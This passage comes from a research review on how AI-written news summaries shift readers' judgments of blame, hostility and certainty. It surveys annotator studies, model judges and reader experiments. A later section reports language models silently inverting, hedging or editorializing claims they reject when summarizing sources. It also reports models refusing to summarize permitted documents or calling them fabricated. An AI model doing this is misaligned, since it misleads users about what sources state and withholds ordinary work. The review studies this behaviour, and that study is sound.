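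Students asked about blame gave the murderer an average score of 2.35, "nobody" 1.36, an emotion 0.82 and the victim 0.49. Men gave the murderer 2.75 on average and women 2.07. This gap is large, but Minnema and colleagues did not test it statistically, and only about 80 students answered the question, perhaps 50 of them women. Men also gave slightly higher scores to the victim and to objects, so they may have given higher scores in general.

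The higher scores from men don't show that men blamed the murderers more, because the question asked students whom "the sentence" accused. A reader can recognize that "A tragic incident occurred in Rome" accuses nobody and still hold the killer fully responsible. A study of attribution also needs to ask readers whom they themselves blame.

Minnema and colleagues then removed individual habits from the scores by standardizing them separately for each person and each option:

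standardized score = (rating − the person's average rating) ÷ the standard deviation of that person's ratings.

Suppose one student rates three sentences 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. Standardizing each student's ratings turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. Minnema and colleagues did this to find out which sentences accuse the murderer more than others, and it is sensible for that purpose. But it would also erase a real difference between groups if one of them saw more blame in every sentence. An audit of summaries should keep both the raw and the standardized ratings.

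The researchers calculated no agreement score because they considered the task subjective, and they trained programs to predict the average reader's judgment. The program that best predicted blame on the murderer explained 61% of the variation in that blame between sentences, but only 24% of the variation in blame on the victim. Such a program would be better at detecting that a summary had reduced the killer's blame than that it had hinted the woman was at fault. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) used it to score rewritten sentences, with a panel of only four women as a check.

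### How far groups differ

No study appears to have had balanced groups of readers rate agency, hostility and certainty in model summaries of contested events. The browser audit by Xia and colleagues relied on two annotators even for its labels of tone. The nearest evidence comes from judgments of politeness, offensiveness, harm and political slant.

Raters' backgrounds make only small differences to politeness ratings. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 506 Americans rate the politeness of work emails from 1 to 5. After controlling for other traits, Black raters scored the same email 0.19 points higher than Asian raters did, women scored it 0.04 lower than men, and people with a college degree scored it 0.15 lower than those who had finished only high school. The largest gap, 0.31, was between people in their early fifties and those under 25. The text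 mattered far more than the reader's background, since the average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6 when other participants rewrote emails to make them more polite.

Offensiveness ratings in the same project differed more between groups. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters found Reddit comments 0.18 points more offensive and Hispanic raters found them 0.41 points less offensive, so Black and Hispanic raters were almost 0.6 points apart. Men's and women's ratings hardly differed.

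*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared regions of the world instead, using 4,554 English-language comments rated by 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religious or sexual groups or gender. The standard deviation of the eight regional majority votes averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for comments chosen at random from those likely to divide people. An even split of eight yes-or-no votes gives about 0.5, so 0.47 looks like deep disagreement between cultures.

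Much of this may be disagreement between individuals. Some regional majorities rested on only three people, and coin tosses would have produced about as high a figure. A better guide is to compare agreement within and between regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.09 to 0.14 with others from their own region and 0.09 to 0.11 with people from elsewhere. In six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders, but agreement within regions was still very low.

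*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about individuals, because all 100 participants rated the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The participants' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. More educated, male and liberal participants tended to see less harm, and those who had encountered more abuse online tended to see more. These patterns are systematic, as Li and colleagues stress, but knowing a person's traits would help little in predicting a rating.

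Group membership matters more when the text is about the group. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of a targeted group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Some of this disagreement would be expected by chance, since two panels from the same group would also sometimes disagree. When they disagreed, outsiders more often saw harm that members did not see in posts about women and Jewish, Black and LGBTQ+ people, but more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people. Assuming that outsiders are always too lenient or always too strict would therefore not correct for the difference.

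Opposing groups can also agree about slant. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. They rated nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. By contrast, each side saw bias against itself in the Beirut coverage. Perceived slant doesn't establish that an answer is wrong or unfair, and these were answers to political questions, not accounts of an event. But the result is a reason to measure how much groups differ instead of assuming that they must.

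For contested events, it is probably more useful to group readers by which side they sympathize with than by age, sex or education. The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students were 3.8 points apart on a scale that spans 8 points, almost half its length. The 0.19-point gap between Black and Asian raters of politeness was about 5% of the scale used. The two studies asked very different questions, and Vallone and colleagues recruited from student associations with strong views, so the contrast exaggerates what an ordinary audience would show. But a panel balanced by age and sex could still consist almost entirely of one side's supporters.

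### Shifts that cancel out

Suppose that supporters of the guards and supporters of the strikers read the steelworks report and rate how hostile the guards seem, from 1 to 5. The guards' supporters give them 2 and the strikers' supporters give them 4. Similar readers from both groups see only a summary, and both groups give the guards 3. For each group *g*,

drift for group *g* = *g*'s average rating of the summary − *g*'s average rating of the source.

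This gives 3 − 2 = +1 for the guards' supporters and 3 − 4 = −1 for the strikers' supporters. Pooled drift weights each group by its share of the readers:

pooled drift = sum over all groups of (share of readers × drift for the group).

With equal groups, the pooled drift is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. If an audit reported only this number, the summary would appear to have changed nothing, although each group's view had moved by a full point. The number also depends on who takes part. If 80% of the readers supported the guards, the pooled drift would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6, and the same summary would appear to make the guards look more hostile.

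A summary could bring the two groups' judgments closer together by leaving out both the union's word "revenge" and the company's claim that its guards had feared for their lives. Readers of the full report could believe whichever statement came from their own side, but readers of the summary would see neither. Some people would welcome that. If the standard is readers' judgments, however, the summary has removed a disagreement that the source left open, and an editor should at least know that.

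A single figure for the size of the group shifts avoids the cancellation:

average group shift = sum over all groups of (share of readers × size of the group's drift, ignoring its sign).

The average group shift in the example is 1. Because this figure can never be negative, random variation alone will push it above zero. To account for this, a second sample from each group can rate the source again. If the two sets of source ratings give an average group shift of 0.2, a summary that also scores 0.2 has not measurably changed anything.

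Small panels can't reliably detect such shifts. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a half-point shift 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, takes about 63 readers of the source and 63 of the summary from that group. Under the same assumptions, detecting a half-point difference between two groups' shifts takes about 126 readers of each text in each group, or 504 people for a single article. Model judges are appealing largely because they avoid the need to recruit so many readers.

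### What a model judge inherits

A model judge normally gives one answer for everybody, and researchers usually validate it by checking that its answer matches the average person's. The judge that compared the certainty of paired texts passed a test of this kind. But a judge can pass such a test and still be wrong about how a minority of readers see the texts. Suppose that 80 of 100 readers belong to group A and 20 to group B, and that they compare 100 pairs of texts for hostility. The groups agree on 70 pairs and see opposite shifts in the other 30. A judge that always gives group A's answer will match the majority on all 100 pairs, but it will match group B only on the 70 where the groups agree.

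Real data seem to show the same problem. When Pei and Jurgens compared their ratings of Reddit comments with an older set of offensiveness scores, the correlation was 0.66 for White raters but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They suspect that mostly White annotators produced the older scores. But the gap could also come from the number of raters in each group. Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average, and in a sample that mirrors the American population, perhaps six came from White people and one from a Black person. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. These raters agreed so little with one another (an alpha of 0.29) that, by the usual formula for the reliability of averages, this difference alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42. To show that a set of labels or a judge matches one group's judgments less well, researchers need equal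 numbers of ratings from each group.

Suvarna and colleagues collected labels from equal numbers of targeted-group members and outsiders. They tested existing moderation tools against the group members' labels, and the tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average. This alone doesn't show that the tools agree more with outsiders, because they might match outsiders' labels just as badly. Comparing the tools' labels with each group's separately would settle this and require no further ratings.

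A majority vote among several models corrects only the errors that most of them don't share. If three judges each make errors on 20% of texts, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong on about 10%. If they all make errors on the same texts, it will still be wrong on 20%. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of how French headlines portray two political parties, acknowledges that its three model annotators may have absorbed the same press framing they were meant to measure. To check, the study had a person code 400 headlines without seeing the models' labels, which gave a kappa of at least 0.76 for two of the main categories. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) names coverage of Israel and Gaza and the French elections of June 2024 as the events for which its model annotators were most likely to share such preconceptions. Agreement between models is therefore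 weakest as evidence on contested events like these.

Judges also respond to wording. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate how severe each event was, from 1 to 5. Compared with a plain headline for the same event, an emotional one with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

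Whether this is a fault depends on the judge's job. A judge that stands in for readers ought to respond to wording if readers do. When twenty people rated how misleading the real headlines were, they scored versions with a negative verb 0.76 points higher than plain ones, and the models scored them 0.33 to 1.06 points higher. But a judge that checks whether a summary describes the same event as its source should not rate the event as worse because the verb is harsher. Giving the models the full article along with the headline cut the effect on severity by 54% to 80%, though it did not eliminate it in any model, so a judge of summaries should always be given the source too.

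All four models also rated a passive version as the least misleading of the five, less misleading than even the plain headline. This suggests that model judges may not notice when a text leaves out who acted.

Human annotators may not label summaries strictly either. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If the source supports two sentences of a summary (1 each) but not the third (0), the summary should get the lowest score, 0. A reader who forms an overall impression is more likely to respond to the average, 0.67, and call the summary faithful.

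To find out which rule people had followed, the researchers had five models label every sentence, then compared each summary's lowest and average scores with the human verdict. The average fitted better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. The models' labels had error rates of up to 29%, so an annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The errors in these sentences included overstated claims and claims credited to the wrong source.

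Developers usually choose the model judge that agrees best with human labels. If annotators pass summaries that contain a single bad sentence, the chosen judge may pass them too. For example, a summary of a protest could have four accurate sentences and a fifth that states as fact the disputed claim that protesters attacked first. Labelling each sentence separately would catch that error, but it wouldn't catch the omission of the protesters' denial.

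## What readers believe after reading the summary

A change that an annotator would flag in a summary may have no effect on what ordinary readers believe. The police-killings experiment showed that wording can change how readers assign blame, but researchers wrote the texts in that experiment. More recent experiments have used texts written by language models, but most measured opinions or trust instead of blame.

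### Accurate history that leans one way

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events. One was the first general strike in the United States, in February 1919, when 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work. The other was the 1968 protest by student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

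Participants read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they first gave it either liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

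| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |

The default version had a small effect. If opinions are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the default version would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two texts had the same effect. But the default version still had about half the effect of the version written to sound liberal, even though nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone.

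The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, whose opinions moved 0.17 points to the right. The default version had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it had none. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the average can't move if no group does. A likely explanation is that the effect is small and shows up only when the groups are combined, but chance could also explain the mismatch. With about 480 readers per version, only a little over half of such experiments would find a significant result if the true effect were 0.14 standard deviations.

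After supplementary tests by Shu and colleagues, the liberal lean in GPT-4o's text looks better supported than its effect on readers. GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning accounts of similar events, such as anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia was closer to the evidence. It also compared whole texts, so the effect could come from the choice of facts, their order or the wording.

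None of the published example questions was about who was to blame. A reader could come to think better of strikes in general without deciding whether Seattle's workers or their employers were at fault in 1919. Most participants probably knew little about either event, so the accounts may have influenced them more than a summary of a familiar war would.

### A one-sided summary above balanced results

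People often defend summaries by saying that readers can check the sources underneath. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page on which those sources were already visible. Each page covered raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, and listed twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

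A control group saw only the results. The other participants also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o, instructed to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms, wrote the summary from the same headlines and snippets. The summary therefore repeated one side's points without adding information.

Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Those who saw the benefits summary rated it 0.38 points higher than the control group, and those who saw the harms summary rated it 0.40 points lower. The two groups ended up almost 0.8 points apart, although both had the same twelve results in front of them. This is good evidence that selection alone can change readers' opinions, even when the omitted facts appear nearby.

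The summaries affected other outcomes less. The harms summary changed people's intentions and policy support by about 0.35 points each. The benefits summary had no significant effect on either, but the two summaries' effects did not differ significantly. Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

The benefits summary had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic. This is relevant to breaking stories, when few readers have any background. But Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, and a clear summary might make a reader feel better informed. People who said they trusted AI were also influenced more by both kinds of summary, on at least some outcomes.

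Participants saw a static page and couldn't open the results. Reading several of the articles might correct the impression left by a one-sided summary, but someone in a hurry might read only the summary. The summaries were also more one-sided than ordinary ones because the researchers had asked for them to be.

Readers may not realize that a summary has affected them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 278 people on Amazon's summaries of product reviews. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the reviews to the summaries, but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. If they also underestimate the influence of news summaries, asking readers whether a summary changed their minds would be a poor way to find out.

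### Summaries of what other people think

People often argue in the comments under reports of contested events, and some platforms now summarize those comments. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of summary on 144 people who read simulated discussion threads. One kind described the main arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

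The percentages made people conform more to the majority than the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarized threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. This could happen when a summary leaves out how many people hold each view. If 40 people in a thread say the police fired first and ten say the protesters attacked first, a summary could accurately read, "Some commenters blame the police, while others blame the protesters."

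Whether that harms the reader depends on why the majority holds its view. If the 40 had watched a video of the shooting, the sentence hides that one account has far better support. If they were repeating a rumour, it protects the reader from believing it just because many people did. A percentage would tell the reader more about the thread in both cases, but in the second it would also be more misleading about the event.

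GPT-4.5 generated the experiment's six threads, which were either civil or toxic, according to CHI 2026 map's review of the experiment, *Narratives and Perspectives*. The review also reports that the summaries had no significant effect on people's willingness to join in. By contrast, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated platforms in which summaries improved the quality of comments but made people engage less. Summaries may therefore also affect which opinions the next reader sees.

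### Tone and framing in one rewritten article

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had language models rewrite a news article in four versions to separate tone from framing. Each version combined a neutral or extreme tone with either several perspectives or only one. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe the results differently. According to the abstract, extreme tone increased negative emotions and lowered trust, while framing had subtler effects, but according to the introduction, tone changed little and framing had more influence on how biased the article seemed. The abstract also reports that a balanced article in an extreme tone seemed especially biased, which resembles partisans' hostile reactions to the Beirut coverage. Telling readers that a language model had changed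 the article raised their trust slightly.

One reason for a weak framing effect could be that the framing hardly changed. The researchers checked it with a program that labelled each sentence as for, against or neutral, and then calculated the entropy of the labels,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of sentences with each label. An article with equal shares of all three labels scores 1.58. An article with only two kinds of sentence, such as neutral and favourable, can score at most 1. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, but the supposedly one-sided versions still scored 1.30 and 1.22. The program must therefore have found sentences on both sides in them, so either some opposing views survived or the program mislabelled them.

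The neutral versions used fewer direct quotations, while the extreme versions often kept or amplified them. Readers of the two versions therefore saw different people quoted, as well as a different tone.

The choice of article limits what the study can show about contested events. The researchers began with three articles and kept the one about the American disaster agency FEMA, partly because rewriting it did not make it too polarizing or factually unstable. Reviewers who read versions of a rejected article said it was "misleading" that the models had left out details such as an attacker's nationality. Such omissions are close to the kind of change that matters most here, a change in who seems to have acted, but rejecting the article removed them from the experiment.

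The groups were also small. Comparing 90 readers with 90 others gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, which is three times the effect of the default history account.

### Making opponents more willing to listen

Softening a partisan text might also help. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether it makes conservatives more receptive to opinion pieces from MSNBC, a liberal American broadcaster. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten headlines, each with a one-line description, in two ways. Other conservatives had rated these ten as the least trustworthy of 20.

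In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The 176 conservative participants saw some headlines in the original wording and some in the new wording. They rated how trustworthy and complete each headline was, and how open they were to its perspective. The rewriting had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

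A separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the milder ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 instead of 63.1 out of 100. This fits the concern that blind comparison makes people notice wording that has no detectable effect on those who read only one version.

In the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences, use passives and adopt a conservative communication style. The executive order in the example was now "viewed as permitting discrimination". The 176 conservatives in this experiment found the new versions less biased, more trustworthy and more complete, and were more open to them. The 172 liberals did not object to the changes and trusted the new versions slightly more.

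This result is encouraging, but the rewriting also weakened the claim. A columnist's accusation became a view attributed to no one, as when chatbots wrote "is seen as" in answers about TikTok. When other conservatives compared the originals with the rewrites, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the milder synonyms. A careful rewrite would say who held the opinion, even if someone could argue that the order's effect was disputed and that the original stated an opinion as fact. The experiment can't show whether conservatives trusted the new headlines because they were fairer or because they accused Trump of less.

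### Simulated readers reacted too strongly

Feroz and Kunst also tested whether language models could have predicted these results. They gave o3-mini each participant's age, gender, race and questionnaire scores and had it answer as that person. The table shows how much rewriting changed the conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Synonyms: people | Synonyms: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
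|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to the perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The simulation predicted four effects from the synonyms that did not appear in people. For the reframed headlines, it predicted the right direction and came close on trust, but its predicted effects on bias and completeness were more than twice as large as those measured in people. o3-mini produced both the rewrites and the simulated responses, which might have biased the predictions in favour of the rewrites, but five other OpenAI models also predicted effects from the synonyms. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react negatively to the reframing.

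The models were also wrong about who would respond most. In the second experiment, all six models predicted larger effects among people who identified strongly with their political side, but the human results didn't show this. People who distrusted the media responded most. Familiarity with a topic strongly predicted how much people trusted a headline about it, but it made almost no difference to the simulated readers in the first experiment.

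A developer who relied on a simulated panel here would have adopted the synonyms and concluded that they worked. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a simulated panel cannot replace the large groups of readers needed to measure drift.

### What the experiments compared

| Experiment | Readers | Difference between the texts | What readers judged |
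|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 1,912 | Selection, order and wording | Related political issues |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | One-sided summary added to the same results | Health issues and policies |
| Govers and colleagues | 144 | Type of summary added to a thread | Political topics |
| Khatiwada and colleagues | 225 | Tone, perspectives and quotations | Trust, bias and emotion |
| Feroz and Kunst, synonyms | 176 | Single words | Trust, bias and openness |
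| Feroz and Kunst, reframing | 348 | Framing, hedges and claim sourcing | Trust, bias and openness |

Only the synonym experiment comes close to isolating the effect of wording, and it found none. This is compatible with the result of the police-killings experiment because the wording changes were different. Calling an attack "criticism" leaves the actor and the accusation in place, while "died in an officer-involved shooting" obscures what the officer did. The synonym experiment also measured trust in the headline rather than judgments of the people in it.

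Deliberately slanted texts had effects of similar size. The liberal history account moved opinions by 0.28 standard deviations, and the one-sided search summaries moved attitudes by 0.25 to 0.27. The reframed headlines raised conservatives' trust by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by how widely ratings varied in a pretest. The default history account, the closest to what a normal user would get, had about half the effect of the slanted texts. The purchase experiment found a much larger effect, but its summaries were chosen because they had changed the sentiment.

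None of these experiments appears to have measured readers' beliefs about who caused an event, whether they meant harm or how certain that was. A planned project on news about Israel and Palestine would come closer. It would measure how models' summaries change the political lean, framing and facts of the news, and survey how those changes affect readers' perceptions of antisemitism and Islamophobia. The project doesn't appear to have any published results.

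A direct test would compare readers of an article with readers of its summary, and add a third group to find the cause of any shift. That group would read the same summary with a single fault repaired, for instance by naming the missing actor. The change in readers' judgments then splits into two parts:

summary − article = (summary − repaired summary) + (repaired summary − article).

Suppose that 60% of people who read the rubber-bullet article hold the police mainly responsible, compared with 48% of those who read a summary that doesn't say who acted and 57% of those who read a version that names the police. Leaving out the actor would then account for 9 points of the 12-point fall, and the summary's other changes for the remaining 3. If naming the police had an effect as small as that of the default history account, a study would need about 800 readers in each group to have an 80% chance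 of detecting it.

### How long an effect might last

None of these experiments has a reported follow-up measurement, so the effects may fade within a day. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the history study's senior author, Daniel Karell, calls its effects modest but suggests they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts.

How far they would compound depends on how much of each effect survives until the next summary. If every summary moves a reader by *s* in the same direction, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next one arrives, the total approaches

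*s* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If each summary shifted readers' views by 0.1 points, and half of the accumulated shift remained when they read the next one, the total would approach 0.2 points. If 90% remained, it would approach a full point, though that is probably too high because readers who already agree with a text have less room to shift further toward it. Both estimates assume that every summary leans the same way. If the leanings were random, their effects would tend to cancel out.

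## Whether prompts and training can keep attributions calibrated

Developers can try to preserve a source's attributions by giving a model better instructions or training it differently. Training may also be part of the reason summaries change those attributions. After a model learns to write from a huge collection of text, developers train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. This teaches it to be careful with dangerous or offensive claims, and it may be just as careful in a summary, where the task is only to report what somebody else wrote.

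Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of invented documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two in a pair differ only in the claim. One claim is something models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other is something they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers had 22 models, some of them successive versions of the same one, summarize every document in one sentence. A model judge then sorted the summaries into eight types, shown here with invented examples.

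| Type | Example | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A study proved that the Sun orbits the Earth. | yes |
| Separate disclaimer | The same, then "[Note: this contradicts established science.]" | yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | no |
| Editorial label | A study falsely claimed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | no |
| Appended correction | A study found that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | no |
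| Reframing | A fictional study has the Sun orbiting the Earth. | no |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | no |
| Silent inversion | A study proved that the Earth orbits the Sun. | no |

The main measure is

faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries for accepted claims − share for rejected claims.

Every model summarized accepted claims faithfully more often than rejected ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In every family tested at two sizes, the larger finished model had the larger gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, faithfully summarizing 99.0% of the accepted claims and 66.7% of the rejected ones. But refusals made up 19.4 points of the 33.3% of rejected claims it did not summarize faithfully, and a refusal leaves readers uninformed without misleading them. A version of the open model Tulu 3 70B had almost the same gap, 31.2 points, but it silently inverted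 23.9% of the rejected claims, which would leave readers believing the opposite of what the document stated.

For disputed political, moral and scientific claims, such as that immigration lowers wages, every model's gap was within 5 points of zero. This result is more reassuring, and it is the most relevant to contested events. Models seem to override a source mainly when they have a firm answer of their own, and they rarely have one about the details of a recent event, such as who threw the first bottle. They may have one about an older war or about what a particular army can do, as when Qwen objected that Yemen's forces could not drop such large bombs.

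### How much of the gap comes from training

Tulu 3's developers published versions of it from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In the next, direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. For the 70B model, the gap rose from 4.2 points after the first stage to 31.2 after the second. The second stage made the changes more common and harder to notice. On health, science and prejudice, silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

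Zahraei and colleagues tested whether safety training was responsible by training an 8B model twice, once with the usual examples and once without those in which the assistant refused, warned or moralized. The filter clearly removed a lot, because the model's score on safety tests dropped from 80.1 to 48.4. Yet the final gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. On safety topics it fell from 40.4 to 32.9, but on mathematics and plain facts it rose from 20.8 to 25.0. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but their figures support a smaller role, since about four fifths of the gap on those topics remained.

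Changing the preferences themselves had a larger effect. The researchers took the 8B version of Tulu 3 from before preference training and trained it on 1,119 new preference pairs, in which the better answer was always a faithful summary of a rejected claim. The gap was 6.3 points before any preference training, 10.7 after training on the new pairs and 21.6 after the usual preference training. The new pairs therefore avoided most of the increase in the gap caused by the usual ones, but did not make the model more faithful than it had been at the start. Part of the improvement over the usual training may also come from using far fewer pairs. Nobody checked whether the retrained model was still safe or capable.

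These experiments are good evidence that later training widens the gap, but they do not show whether the cause is DPO itself or the preferences it learns from. Another method might learn the same habit from the same pairs. Results from a program that scores answers for Tulu 3's training suggest that the preferences are the cause. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on disputed claims but in only 78.6% on safety topics, and for plain factual errors it usually scored the unfaithful answer higher.

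### When a correction is right

Zahraei and colleagues apply their standard only when someone asks what a text claims, not whether the claim is true. If someone asks whether drinking bleach cures an infection, they need to hear that it doesn't, whatever an article claims. But if they ask what the article claims, they need an accurate report, which they may want in order to refute it. Zahraei and colleagues also let the model openly disagree with the article, provided that it keeps the disagreement separate from the summary.

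A silent correction is hard to defend even when the model is right, because readers can't tell that the source made a false claim and so can't judge how far to trust that source on anything else. If the model is wrong, they have no way to notice. Errors are more likely with a recent event, because the model may be "correcting" a report with what it learned about an older event.

A summary can report a claim without endorsing it by naming the source and keeping any correction apart:

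> The ministry's statement blames the strikers for the explosion. [Note: the fire service's report, published the next day, blames a gas leak.]

The study's judge counts phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful, if the document presents its claim as proven. That seems wrong for news, where "according to" is an ordinary way to source a claim. "Supposedly" is different because it adds a doubt that the source didn't express.

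The distinction affects how to interpret the study's most realistic figures. When seven models summarized 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, the judge marked 37% to 46% of the summaries as unfaithful. Hedging accounted for more than half of these for every model, and silent inversions almost disappeared. Some of the hedged summaries must have added unwarranted doubt, but others may only have contained "the author claims" about a stranger's post, as a careful journalist's summary would.

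### What instructions achieved

Zahraei and colleagues also told 15 of the models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment. The median improvement on rejected claims was 8.8 points, but the effect varied widely:

| Model | Faithful without the instruction | Faithful with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
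| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

Gemma got worse because the instruction banned the separate disclaimers it had often added after reporting a prejudiced claim, and it expressed disagreement less openly instead. An instruction that allowed a separate note might avoid this, but the study didn't try one. Even GPT-4o still inverted some claims. One document concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, but GPT-4o's summary said the researchers found no evidence for that.

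Asking models to reason before summarizing often made their summaries less faithful. The share of rejected claims that Llama 3.1 70B reported faithfully fell from 69.6% to 54.3%. Claude's share fell to 10.3%, largely because it argued that the documents were misinformation and then described them as fabricated or satirical.

Other instructions have had similarly mixed results. Asking models to keep the source's degree of certainty did more to even out overstatements and understatements than to reduce the number of errors, and asking them to keep an article's moral framing led them to add moral language. Instructions are easy to try and worth testing on each model, but they can't guarantee that a particular summary is calibrated.

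A more direct intervention changes the numbers inside the model. In Gemma 3 27B, Zahraei and colleagues found a direction that separated documents with rejected claims from those with accepted ones. Shifting the model along a closely related direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% in a test of 100, though shifting it too far made the benefit collapse. One end of the direction was linked to "according" and its translations, and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". The direction thus seems to affect whether the model reports what a source says or distances the summary from it.

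### Hedges that express the model's own doubt

Training can also teach models to hedge. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a method for question answering that they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It creates training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Split each answer into its separate claims.
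3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how often its other answers contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence.
5. Write the answer again with the hedge in it, and train the model on the result.

The confidence in step 3 is

confidence = 1 − (answers that contradict the claim ÷ all the answers compared).

A value between 0.4 and 0.55 becomes "possible", one between 0.55 and 0.7 "likely", and one above 0.9 "certain". The researchers used 5,654 questions with ten answers each, and skipped the second step because nearly every answer contained a single claim.

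They then scored how well the model's wording matched its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. The score for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the main set of questions. Asking the model to express uncertainty had raised its score only to 0.58. Across three sets of questions, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

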